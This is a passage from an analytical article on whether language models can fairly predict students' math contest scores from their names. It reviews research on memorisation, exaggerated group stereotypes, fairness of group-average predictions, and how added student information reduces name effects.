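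Accuracy on rare surnames is another clue to whether a model is inferring or recalling, though it is harder to interpret. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared language models with BISG, a standard method for estimating people's ethnicity from their surname and where they live. The models' advantage was largest for surnames missing from the Census list, which they are least likely to have memorized. This suggests that they inferred ethnicity from the form of the name. With contest scores, high accuracy on rare names could instead mean that the model memorized the results, because an unusual full name on an award list identifies a single student.

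Shared names can show whether a model is recalling past results, because a model that has memorized a winner's result will also predict a high score for an ordinary entrant with the same name. If its predictions are consistently higher for winners' namesakes than for students with similar names, but the namesakes' actual scores are not, the model is applying the winners' results to the wrong students.

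Results from after the training cutoff offer the most direct test, but accuracy can drop on them either because the model can no longer rely on recall or because the newer cases are harder to predict. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was 21 points more accurate at ordering pairs of AI systems than a ranking by release date for systems from before its cutoff, and 4 points less accurate for later systems, which suggests recall. In another data set, Shan and colleagues found that Claude's accuracy fell from older to newer systems by about as much as that of their regression on name features. The regression has no memorized results to draw on, so the newer systems were harder to order. Researchers predicting student scores should likewise check whether the group regression gets worse from one year to the next before they attribute a model's decline to recall.

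Researchers can also look at unpublished results within a single year. Some high scorers don't give permission to appear on award lists, and a model that relies on recall should do worse for them than for equally good students whose names are public. Researchers could also leave out the top 5% of students. If the model uses information that applies to all students, the narrower range of scores would lower a correlation of 0.30 only to about 0.27. A drop to nearly zero would mean that almost all of the model's apparent accuracy came from the top students, whose results are most likely to be online.

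## Stereotypes, true group averages and exaggerated differences

A model that can't distinguish between individual students may still be right about group averages. If its predictions for Chinese and Thai names differ by as much as the real average scores of Chinese American and Thai American contestants, it has learned a real group difference. Its predictions are wrong if the real difference is half as large or doesn't exist.

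A stereotype is a belief about a group that someone applies to its members. The belief may match the group's actual average, exaggerate how the group differs from others, or be wrong in some other way. Calling a predicted score stereotyped therefore doesn't establish whether it is wrong, or how.

### Four cases

The invented contest with two equally large groups, A and B, can illustrate the possibilities.

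| Case | Actual averages (A, B) | Predictions (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct group averages | 62, 52 | 62, 52 |
| Exaggerated difference | 62, 52 | 67, 47 |
| Difference with no basis | 57, 57 | 62, 52 |
| Correct average mistaken for a fact about one student | 62, 52 | 62, 52 |

The numbers for the last case are the same as for correct group averages. The mistake is in how someone uses the prediction, so making the model's group averages more accurate wouldn't prevent it. Suppose a teacher sees "52" next to a girl's name and concludes that she is a weak contestant. With a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, about a third of group B scores below 37 or above 67, so the teacher has learned very little about her.

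Models also sometimes predict a difference that is too small or in the wrong direction, although neither mistake fits the usual picture of a stereotype.

### A formula for exaggeration

According to the "kernel of truth" hypothesis, stereotypes start from a real difference that people then exaggerate. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, test it on language models with a formula from a 2016 paper by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues:

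predicted mean = (1 + γ) × own group's mean − γ × comparison group's mean

If γ (gamma) is 0, each group's prediction is its actual mean. If γ is 0.5, the prediction is 1.5 × 62 − 0.5 × 52 = 67 for group A and 1.5 × 52 − 0.5 × 62 = 47 for group B. The predicted gap is 20 points, twice the real one. In general, the predicted gap is (1 + 2γ) times the real gap. The midpoint stays at 57 whatever γ is, so γ measures how much the gap is exaggerated, not whether the predictions are too high overall.

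For equally large groups, a γ of 0.5 is also the point where exaggeration cancels the whole benefit of knowing a student's group. The predicted gap is then twice the real one, and predicting 67 and 47 gives exactly the same average squared error as predicting 57 for every student. Any more exaggeration makes the predictions worse than ignoring the group.

Negative values mean that the model understates the difference. At −0.5 both groups get 57, and below that the groups swap places.

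The formula can't produce a difference between groups whose real averages are equal. If both average 57, it gives 57 for both, whatever the value of γ. Estimating γ also requires dividing by the real difference, so the estimates become very unstable when that difference is small.

Nobody knows the real difference between White and Thai contestants' average scores on the AMC 10. If White contestants averaged 10 points higher, the gap of about 20 points in GPT-4o mini's main results would imply a γ of about 0.5, roughly the break-even point. The gap of 1.0 point in its second set of results would imply a γ of −0.45, which almost erases the difference. The two gaps can't both be accurate, whatever the real difference is.

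### Evidence from politics, inkblots and personality

The studies that measure exaggeration directly cover attitudes, perception and personality, not math scores. Their advantage is that the researchers had real answers from people in each group.

Jeoung and colleagues used a long-running American election survey in which Democrats and Republicans place themselves on scales, mostly from 1 to 7, for issues such as government health insurance. Six models then placed the two parties on the same scales. The average γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, so all six were past the break-even point. Part of the exaggeration may come from the wording, since a party's position can be more extreme than its voters' views. But people who answered the same question about the parties exaggerated less than the models did, with an average γ of 0.44.

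The estimates vary a lot, with standard deviations from 0.7 to 2.2 for the models. On a questionnaire about moral values, five of the models had averages between 0.02 and 0.90, and Llama 3 8B had −0.33. How much a model exaggerates evidently depends on the subject, so a γ estimated for politics shouldn't be assumed to hold for math.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) is a survey benchmark that covers more subjects and newer models. The researchers gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to an American and an international survey, and asked the models to predict each person's answers. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model.

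Some of the jump from 10% to over 60% could come from the models making members of each group too much alike, rather than from exaggerating the differences between groups. Variance explained depends on how much people within a group differ, as well as on the gap between groups. Suppose the true averages are 62 for group A and 52 for group B, and group explains 10% of the variation in actual scores. If a model predicts 62 for everyone in group A and 52 for everyone in group B, it has both averages right, but group explains 100% of the variation in its predictions.

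Chen and colleagues also compare the size of the gaps between groups. For each question, they calculate the share of each group that chose answers at the high end of the scale, then subtract the lowest share from the highest. The models' gaps were typically two to four times as large as the real ones.

Some of the exaggerated differences barely exist among real people. When asked whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, real respondents with different education levels differ by less than 5 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differ by 74 points. In 28% of the comparisons on the international survey, Sonnet produced a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 points or less.

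Even this comparison probably overstates how wrong the models are about groups, because the prompt asked for a single answer per person. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the best guess is "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second. These guesses turn a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap, even if the model's estimates of the true shares are accurate. A prompt for a test score doesn't have this problem, since the model can answer with the group's average. So the benchmark is a reason to suspect that models exaggerate gaps in AMC scores, but it doesn't show by how much.

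Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally tied answers to demographics more tightly than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, so better models may not stop doing this by themselves. Giving the models a person's demographics also didn't make them good at predicting that person's answers. On the international survey, all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a lookup table of the most common answers among people with the same demographics.

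The most direct evidence on differences with no basis comes from Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They showed people inkblots and abstract art and asked for words that came to mind. Other participants predicted which words would be chosen by certain groups, such as men and women, Republicans and Democrats, or morning and night people. Two models, including GPT-4o mini, did both tasks.

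The researchers then showed the models a list of words and had them guess which of the two groups the list belonged to. If the guesses are right only about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, the two groups' lists are practically indistinguishable.

| Words | Correct guesses about the group |
|---|---|
| People's own associations | 46–60% |
| People's predictions for groups | 57–79% |
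| GPT-4o mini's predictions for groups | 71–99.9% |

The groups hardly differed in what they saw. People who made predictions exaggerated the differences somewhat, while GPT-4o mini's predictions for the groups had almost nothing in common. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' predictions barely resembled what real group members had written, so they call this "stereotype hallucination" rather than exaggeration.

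The prompt may have encouraged this. To study how expectations create stereotypes, the researchers falsely told both people and models that research had found significant differences between the groups. A model that accepts this claim has to produce some difference. The study also used images about which no group has a known opinion, whereas a language model's training text contains a lot about math contests. Still, the study shows that GPT-4o mini, which produced most of the published AMC predictions, can invent group differences from almost no evidence.

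A defender of the models could cite *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak, 2025), which had GPT-4 fill in a short personality questionnaire 1,000 times as an American in English and 1,000 times as a South Korean in Korean. Real Americans score higher than real South Koreans on all five traits, and so did the Americans GPT-4 simulated. Whether GPT-4 also exaggerated the differences depends on the unit used to measure them.

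| Trait | Real gap, points | GPT-4's gap, points | Real gap, standard deviations | GPT-4's gap, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 understated four of the five gaps in points but overstated four of them in standard deviations, because its imaginary people varied far less than real ones. Predicted AMC scores are in points, so the relevant exaggeration would be in points too.

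The result also depended on the language. When GPT-4 played people of both nationalities in Korean, the difference in agreeableness reversed. Still, getting the direction right is an achievement, and it means that a difference between the averages a language model predicts may be at least partly real.

### How the predicted gaps compare with US data

The gender gap on the AMC 10 is the only predicted gap that can be checked directly against published contest results. Boys averaged about 9 points more than girls on the 2008 AMC 10A, while GPT-4o mini's averages for boys' and girls' names in its main results differ by a point at most. The model understated the gap, and for White and Hispanic names it put girls slightly ahead. If it had simply absorbed the stereotype that boys are better at math, it would probably have predicted a clear advantage for boys.

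The model predicts higher school math scores for girls than for boys. This at least matches the direction of real differences in grades, but there is no specific test to check the size of the predicted gap against.

The available data on ethnicity are much worse. In 1991, Education Week reported an analysis of a national study of 24,500 eighth graders, in which the roughly 1,500 Asian American students, as a group, scored higher in math than White students. GPT-4o mini likewise predicts slightly higher scores for Chinese names than for White names. But the study is decades old, and it combines groups for which the model predicts very different scores. White students also have higher averages than Hispanic students on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main national school test, and the model's predictions differ in the same direction. Neither result gives an expected difference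 in AMC 10 points, especially because the contest attracts a small and unusual part of each group.

Averages for all Asian American students can hide much lower results in some groups. According to a summary from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, an organization in Minnesota broke down the state's 2011 test results by home language. More than half of Asian students were proficient in both math and reading, but some groups did much worse than the overall figure suggested.

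Low scores among some Southeast Asian groups offer little support for GPT-4o mini's low predictions for Thai names, because those groups are mostly not Thai. *Rising Up* (2026), a report from the advocacy group SEARAC, describes Southeast Asian American communities as sharing a history of displacement after American military action in their homelands. Its long list of examples includes Hmong, Lao, Khmer and Vietnamese communities but not Thai Americans.

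The share of adults with at least a bachelor's degree differs greatly between these groups. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Education and the Model Minority Myth* gives the figures, from 2023 census survey data.

| Group | Bachelor's degree or higher |
|---|---|
| Indian | 77% |
| Chinese | 58% |
| Thai | 48% |
| US average | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 34% |
| Hmong | 25% |
| Cambodian | 22% |
| Laotian | 19% |

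Children of educated parents tend to do better in school, so adults' degrees are evidence, though only indirect, about children's math scores. They suggest that Thai American students might do somewhat worse than Chinese American students and better than the national average. GPT-4o mini's predictions for Thai Americans were the lowest of any group in the experiment. There seem to be no published AMC or national math averages for Thai Americans to check these predictions against, so they could exaggerate a real difference, reflect a difference that doesn't exist or, less plausibly, match the true average.

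### How a stereotype could get into the score

The best-supported explanation starts with associations in the training text. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024) tested models for such associations in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, before anyone had published AMC predictions. They combined 400 first names from 40 groups with 730 descriptions and measured the probability that seven models assigned to each sentence, adjusting for names that are unlikely in any sentence. In Llama 3 8B, Chinese women's names were associated with "good at math", "quiet" and "very smart". About 80% of the descriptions had no significant association with any group.

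Siddique and colleagues also asked four larger models to invent a character for each name and told them to avoid stereotypes. A simple classifier could still pick the character's ethnicity and gender from 40 combinations 18% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 33% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 2.5% by chance. That doesn't necessarily make the descriptions false. Religion was the most useful clue, and it is reasonable to guess that a character with a Thai name is Buddhist, since more than nine in ten people in Thailand are.

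These are old models. In later work, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo showed that associations with names extend to numerical predictions, and Chen and colleagues compared models' group differences with those among real people. Without such a comparison, an association can't show whether a model is exaggerating.

Stories written by models contain similar associations. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) found that characters named Maria were more often struggling students than star students, while those named Sarah or John were more often stars. There were exceptions, such as Priya, who was more often the star, but only in one model's stories.

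*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons why training text could lead a model to stereotypes rather than accurate averages. Outsiders often write the text that mentions a group, because people rarely state their own ethnicity when they write about other things. Training also rewards a model for the most likely continuation, which discourages variety. The paper tested four models from 2023 by having them answer as members of different groups. For some groups, such as people with impaired vision, the answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group wrote. A name may cause less of this problem than a label, since authors' names often appear next to their text. When Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with typical names,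 the answers often moved closer to those of real Black participants. This research concerns written opinions, so applying it to predicted scores is conjecture.

Contests might add a further distortion. Jeoung and colleagues explain that a trait seems typical of a group if it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if few members have it. Their example is red hair, which about 10% of people of Irish descent have, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Very high scores in the invented contest are also rare in group A but much more common there than elsewhere. A model that had read mainly about top scorers could therefore overestimate the gap between the averages. Nobody has tested whether this happens with the AMC.

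National test rankings are another possible source of the predictions. Thailand usually scores well below the United States on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, while the Chinese regions that take part usually score far above it. A model might apply a country's rank to an American student with a name from that country. This would explain the predictions for Chinese and Thai names, but it fits Indian names poorly. Two Indian states took part in PISA once, in 2009, and came near the bottom, yet GPT-4o mini made high predictions for Indian names, and Llama 3.2 made its highest predictions for them. At most, rankings explain some of the predictions. They would also be poor evidence about students who grew up in American schools, often with parents who came to study or work in skilled jobs.

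Rare names might also affect scores because of how models split them into tokens. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* examined which first names the software behind 12 models treats as a single token and which ones it splits, as it might split Emilee but not Emily. Among 7,469 fairly common names, about 47% of typically White names, 46% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 18% of typically Black names were a single token for at least one model. The study doesn't separate Chinese names from Thai ones. In three open models, whole and split names from the same group differed in how readily the models connected them with promise or competence, even when the names were equally common and about the same length. The study doesn't claim that splitting is the cause, and Bhetwal and colleagues found that the models they tested preferred more popular names but that the number of tokens didn't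 seem to affect which names they preferred. If rarity lowers the scores for Thai names, the reason may be that few of them appear in the training data, rather than how they are split.

Finally, the prompt itself leaves little room for a sensible answer. It rules out further context and demands a bare number, so a model that follows it can't reply that it doesn't know. Two earlier results suggest that a different prompt might reduce the gaps:

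- Asking GPT-4 to give reasons reduced Jeoung and colleagues' measure of how far it relied on a party's most distinctive positions from 115 to 33. This doesn't work for every model and every wording, since a warning about stereotypes raised the same measure for Llama 3 8B from 11 to 17.
- *What’s in a Name?*, a study of GPT-4 and other models, found that their advice was worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, but that a relevant number in the prompt could counteract this.

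For the AMC 10, the obvious number to add is the contest average. It is unknown whether adding it would bring the predictions for different groups closer together or only lower them all.

### Is it reasonable to predict from a group average?

Groups differ in their average math scores. If a name is the only information available and it gives some information about the student's group, the group's average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. Some people would therefore say that predicting scores from names is not a problem as long as the averages are right, and that discomfort is the only reason to ignore the name and accept larger errors.

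This defense is strongest with the added point that ignoring the name doesn't avoid group averages. A model that predicts 57 for every entrant is using the average of a larger group, everyone who takes the contest. The smaller groups' averages don't have to be exact either, because predictions based on a moderately exaggerated gap, with γ below 0.5, are still more accurate than predicting 57 for everyone.

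The mathematics is correct. Whether it applies to predicted AMC scores depends on five assumptions.

Boys and girls have different average scores on the AMC 10. There are no published averages for the ethnic groups, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 differ on whether they rank Chinese or White names first.

GPT-4o mini did not reliably estimate the size of the gaps between groups. It nearly missed the one known gap, and its two estimates of the White–Thai gap differ by a factor of 20.

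A name often identifies a student's group, but mistakes make the difference between group averages less useful for prediction, and some families don't fit the categories. For example, many Thai families of Chinese descent have Thai surnames. If the model has separate averages for "Chinese" and "Thai" students, it isn't obvious which one should apply to their children.

Using a group's average to predict a student's score assumes that the student is a random member of the group. Entrants to a difficult, voluntary contest are not a random sample, so the average for the whole group is the wrong one to use, especially if everyone on the list has already passed the same high cutoff.

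The defense assumes that nothing better than the name is known about the student. This is true in the experiment, because the researchers deliberately left out everything else. In practice, someone who has a list of students' names will usually also have a grade, a past score or some homework, and the defense gets weaker with every additional fact about the student.

So the defense works if the model's estimates of group averages are accurate and the user knows nothing about the student except the name. Nobody has shown that existing name-only predictions meet these conditions.

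### When an accurate estimate may still be unfair

Suppose all five assumptions hold and a school predicts scores from the correct group averages, 62 for group A and 52 for group B. It invites every student with a predicted score of at least 60 to a training program, so everyone in group A is invited and nobody in group B is. With 100 students in each group, about 45 of those invited would score below 60, and about 30 of those left out would score 60 or more.

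The school could reply that its predictions are fair in one respect, because they are correct on average within each group, even though they are too high for some students and too low for others. But the model predicts 52 for a student from group B who would score 80, and 62 for an equally good student from group A. Every such pair has the same gap in favor of group A. When the group averages differ, a prediction based on group alone cannot be correct on average for each group and also be the same for equally good students. Matching both averages requires a different prediction for each group, so equally good students from different groups get different predictions.

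Which standard to use is a moral question that better data can't answer. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo write that in a fair world, names without other information should not lead to different expectations. This is wrong as a claim about accuracy whenever group averages really differ, but it is much more convincing as a claim about how to treat people, because a student can't control the average of people with similar names and shouldn't have to outperform it before a teacher takes notice.

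High expectations can also be a burden. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo argue that East and South Asian students face undue pressure, and that other people may credit their achievements to their ethnicity. A boy named Wang who is struggling with algebra might wait longer for help if his teacher has seen a predicted score of 135.

The objection is weaker when nobody makes decisions about individuals. Someone deciding how many exam booklets or hard practice problems to order for 1,000 entrants needs only an average, and errors about single students largely cancel out. Accurate group averages would be useful here, although last year's contest results would probably be more useful.

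## Predictions from a student's work, and what adding a name changes

Two students named Daniel Garcia write different essays and make different mistakes, so a model can use their work to tell them apart. How well it can do this depends on the kind of work and on whether the model was trained on other students' results.

### Essays, answers and earlier scores

The strongest results come from essays. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used short essays that children wrote at age 11 about their aspirations. Language models turned each essay into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content and style, and Wolfram trained statistical models on those numbers and other features of the writing. The trained models predicted the children's cognitive ability, both at 11 and later, and how far they eventually got in education. For both, the predictions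 were about as accurate as those from teachers' assessments and more accurate than those from genetic data.

Essays, genetic data and teachers' assessments together explained 70% of the variance in cognitive ability and 38% of the variance in educational attainment, or correlations of about 0.84 and 0.62. The only figure for the essay alone is secondhand, from a forum post about *Large language models predict cognition and education*. It gives 37–59% of the variance in academic achievement, or correlations of 0.61 to 0.77. Even the lowest of these correlations is well above 0.45, the highest limit in any of the surname studies.

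Some of this accuracy may still come from the child's home, since parents influence vocabulary and spelling. Wolfram's models were also trained on data from children whose results were known. A chatbot given one essay and asked for a score has had no such training.

In math, a record of earlier answers is more direct evidence than an essay. Knowledge-tracing models are small programs that learn from many students' answers to predict whether a student will get the next question right. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) found that these models predict students' answers more accurately than language models do.

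The gap may depend on how people use the language model. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), one model summarizes a student's record in words and another predicts the student's answers from the summary. With GPT-4o or GPT-5 and no special training, this method rivaled the best knowledge-tracing models. On synthetic data, it also needed far fewer training examples to reach a similar accuracy. A language model may therefore suit a school with few records, while a platform with millions of answers can train a cheaper model. Both studies test predictions of answers to single questions, so neither gives a correlation with a later test score.

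An earlier test score is often so informative that a language model can add little. In the algebra trial from *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a conventional model first used earlier scores and other data to sort 19,053 students into groups of ten with similar predictions. GPT-4o mini then picked the likely higher scorer from each pair within a group. Its picks added statistically significant information, but they improved the trial's precision only about as much as adding 3% more students would have. The researchers used pairs because GPT-4o mini's predictions for one case at a time tended to be too similar. For example, when asked about each of about 1,000 criminal defendants separately, it predicted that none would reoffend.

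GPT-4.1 did poorly at judging students from what they said while working. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten students who talked through chemistry problems in a tutoring program. At each of 630 steps, GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that the student would get it right.

| | Student's last remark only | Remark, problem, earlier inputs and tutor's feedback |
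|---|---|---|
| Correlation with actual success | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Average predicted success | 69% | 83% |
| Actual success | 36% | 36% |

More context made the ranking slightly better and the overestimate much worse. When the researchers asked the same questions again, the two sets of answers correlated at about 0.77, so GPT-4.1 was fairly reliable and almost always too optimistic. Borchers and colleagues suspect that models learn mostly from polished expert solutions, which contain little of the confusion of real beginners. (With only ten students, the correlations mostly measure whether GPT-4.1 can tell which steps will go well, rather than which students are better.)

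### A small error can mean very little

Dong, Buchakjian-Tweedy and colleagues (2026) had much more material on each student in *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance*. They used 16,851 exchanges between students and an AI tutor in a university course on artificial intelligence. They also had assignment scores for 175 student-semesters, each covering one student in one semester.

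In this study, the researchers reduced each chat log to 14 numbers, such as how many prompts the student wrote, how long those prompts were and on how many days the student was active. They then fitted six conventional predictors, none of them a language model, to these numbers. The most accurate one, which combines many small decision trees, was off by an average of 3.023 points on a 100-point scale.

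Guessing the median score for every student was off by 3.138 points. The predictions were only 0.114 points closer, with a 95% interval from 0.245 points better to 0.013 points worse, so the improvement may be zero.

Guessing works so well here because 160 of the 175 scores were above 90 and the median was about 96, so predicting 96 for everyone comes close for most students. On the 2008 AMC 10A, where scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points, guessing the same middling score for everyone would have been off by about 18 points on average. An average error therefore means little unless it is compared with the error of a constant guess.

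The best predictor made its largest errors on the lowest-scoring quarter of the class, the students a teacher would most want to identify. It was off by 7.3 points on average for these 45 students, who accounted for 62% of its total error. Guessing the class mean, which is lower than the median, was off by 6.7 points for these students but was less accurate for the class as a whole.

Exam scores varied more than assignment scores, but the chat logs didn't clearly help predict either. The researchers even had an advantage over a real forecaster, since the logs covered the whole semester and may have included chats from after some of the assignments.

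A student's work could still be useful for prediction. The 14 numbers describe how students used the tutor but don't measure whether their reasoning was correct. The study also didn't test whether the logs improve predictions based on a student's earlier grades.

### Predicting a class is different from predicting a student

Language models can do much better at a similar-sounding task, predicting how a whole class will do on a question. *Take Out Your Calculators* used 631 multiple-choice math questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), for which the share of American students who answered correctly is public. The researchers had models simulate classes of up to 300 students. The prompt gave each student a grade and a skill level, from "Below Basic" to "Advanced".

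The researchers then compared the share of simulated students who got each question right with the share of real students who did. With three of Google's Gemma models combined, the correlations were 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Asking models directly what percentage of students would answer correctly gave correlations between −0.14 and 0.14.

Names made a difference to the simulations. These are the correlations for classes of 50 students, all played by one of the smaller Gemma models:

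| How the prompt identified the students | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identification | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ID numbers | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One first name for the whole class | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Different first names from four ethnic groups | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

ID numbers also helped, so part of the benefit may come from giving each student a different label. Names could also add variety in some other way or activate stereotypes that happen to make the class more realistic, but the researchers can't tell which. When everyone in a class had the same name, the grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 for Eun to 0.77 for Inaaya. The averages of these correlations for each ethnic group ranged only from 0.60 to 0.64.

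The correlation of 0.82 is across questions, so it doesn't show that models can predict individual students' scores. If someone shuffled the names among the simulated students after they had answered everything, each student would have another student's answers, but the share of correct answers to each question would stay the same, and so would the correlation. The simulation can therefore be right about every question without any information about who is good at math. The researchers also supplied each student's skill level in the prompt, which a name-only prediction would have to guess.

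The simulations were also poor at predicting students' wrong answers. The most common wrong answer in the simulated class matched the most common one among real students on only 31–47% of questions. Picking at random from the three or four wrong options would match 25–33% of the time. The simulations would therefore give a teacher little help in finding out what a particular student misunderstands.

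Models that are good at math often simulate students poorly. Llama 3.3 70B itself answered 92% of the NAEP questions correctly, but its simulated classes matched real ones relatively poorly. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) used 489 NAEP questions to place 11 models on the same ability scale as real students. OpenAI's o3-mini scored at the 98th percentile in grade 4 math even when the prompt told it to act as an average fourth grader. The same kind of instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B from above the 99th percentile to about the 19th. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student in both subjects and all three grades.

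These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But even a perfect imitation of an average fourth grader would not show how a particular fourth grader would score.

### The same work from a different student

To measure the effect of identity, researchers keep a student's work the same and change only the clues about who wrote it. If the task is to grade the work, the grade should stay the same, but models don't always ignore these clues. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of research on language models in education, cites a finding that prompts with men's names led to more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts with women's names.

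*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether clues about a student's background change the grade a model gives in math, where an answer is either right or wrong. It used two sets of answers to the same calculations. In one, the student's mother buys organic quinoa at Whole Foods, and in the other she buys rice at Dollar General. Other clues included a Tesla or a pickup truck, and violin recitals or quinceañeras. Each set had four correct answers out of six, so each deserved 67%. Eight models graded each set 30 times, making 480 gradings in all.

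Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the poorer student about 10 points less, and GPT-4 Turbo about 2 points less. GPT-4o mini gave the poorer student 1 point more, but the difference was not significant. The other five models scored the two students identically, but apparently only because they missed the errors and gave both full marks every time, so their results don't show whether they would penalize the two students equally for errors they noticed.

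The experiment is a useful warning but weak evidence of a general bias against poorer students. All 240 gradings on each side used the same set of answers. Thirty repetitions show that a model reacts to this pair of texts, but a different pair might produce a smaller gap or one in the opposite direction. The models are also old.

Removing a name or a mention of a shopping trip doesn't necessarily hide a student's demographics. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o guess whether the students who wrote 5,592 school essays were native speakers of English. It guessed for nearly every essay and was right about 82% of the time. But 90% of the essays came from native speakers, so always guessing "native speaker" would have been right more often, and the 82% isn't much evidence of skill.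 GPT-4o guessed the student's gender for only about 8% of the essays, but it was right for 92% of those.

In a separate session, GPT-4o scored the essays from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared its scores with those of human graders. Among authors whose language background it had identified correctly, its errors were about 0.2 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the others, the difference was close to zero. The researchers found little sign of gender bias.

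One explanation is that GPT-4o detects that the writer is a non-native speaker and scores the essay differently because of that. Another is that essays with the clearest signs of second-language writing are harder to score. The study can't separate the two because it compares different essays rather than different versions of the same essay.

UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* (2024) is an early attempt to compare a model's estimates with standardized scores. The tutoring nonprofit had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus read the transcripts of 66 tutoring sessions and estimate each student's score on STAR Math, which is scored from 0 to 1400. The gap between estimated and real scores did not differ significantly by race, but with so few sessions, the study could easily have missed a large bias. UPchieve also noticed that the models' estimates tended to follow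 students' claims to be bad at math, whether or not those claims were true, which could put modest students at a disadvantage. A weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave more than 90% of the students either 0 or 1400.

### How much more information helps

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this question. The researchers had six models play a school counselor and answer multiple-choice questions about a student, such as whether the student belongs in an honors class. They scored each answer from 1 to 4. They described the student with labels such as "low-income" or "Asian female" rather than names, and compared the answers with those for "a student". They also varied how much information the prompt included about the student, from the label alone to grades and attendance.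 They collected 243,000 responses.

| Average effect of the label, in points on the 4-point scale | Little or vague information | Concrete information |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Socioeconomic labels | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Racial labels | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Concrete facts, such as a grade point average of 2.8 and 88% attendance, reduced the effect of race by about 60% and the effect of social class by about 75%. The remaining effects may be partly noise, because the average size of the differences between groups is above zero even for a model that treats every group the same.

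When the label was the only information about the student, the differences could be large. On a question about plans after graduation, students labeled low-income received ratings 0.59 points below an unlabeled student's, and students labeled affluent received ratings 0.39 points above. In college counseling, students labeled Asian received higher ratings than unlabeled students, much as Chinese names get high AMC 10 predictions.

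Some results differed from the averages. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labeled students 0.29 points higher on average when it had their grades and attendance, while GPT-5.2 showed very little bias at any level of information. In some cases, more information reversed the effect instead of shrinking it. When the prompt described immigrant students in vaguely positive terms, the models were more likely to blame their problems on a lack of effort than they were for unlabeled students. When average grades and attendance were added, the models became more sympathetic to immigrant students than to unlabeled ones, by a similar margin.

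Vague descriptions can also let background labels skew ratings. When the prompt called a student "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged" without giving any grades, the models rated nearly every labeled group higher than the unlabeled student. Stating a student's background seems to have softened the effect of the negative description.

It is unclear how large the effect should be, because the counseling study had no real students and therefore no outcomes. For predicted scores, test theory gives an answer. Suppose a student from a group with average m has an earlier score x, and that score has reliability r within the group. If average scores don't change from one test to the next, the best prediction of the next score is:

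r × x + (1 − r) × m

This is Kelley's formula, named after the statistician Truman Kelley. In the invented contest, group A averages 62 and group B averages 52. If one student from each group has an earlier score of 70 and the reliability is 0.8, the best predictions are 68.4 for the student from group A and 66.4 for the student from group B. Without the earlier score, the predictions would be 62 and 52, so one test result reduces the effect of the group from 10 points to 2. If both students average 70 over two such tests, the reliability rises to 0.89 and the difference falls to about 1.1 points.

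So even a perfectly accurate forecaster would give the student's group a little weight, unless the evidence about the student were perfect. If the model's predictions for two students with the same record differ by much more than that, it is giving the group too much weight or using the wrong averages for it. The group should not affect a grade at all, because grading means judging the work on the page.

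### Scoring a record with the name kept, removed and swapped

Anyone with access to a model can check whether a name affects its predictions from a real student's record. The record might include a ninth grader's score of 78 on last year's AMC 10B and 15 correct answers on a practice exam. The tester asks the model to predict a score with the student's name, then without it, then with other names, and changes nothing else.

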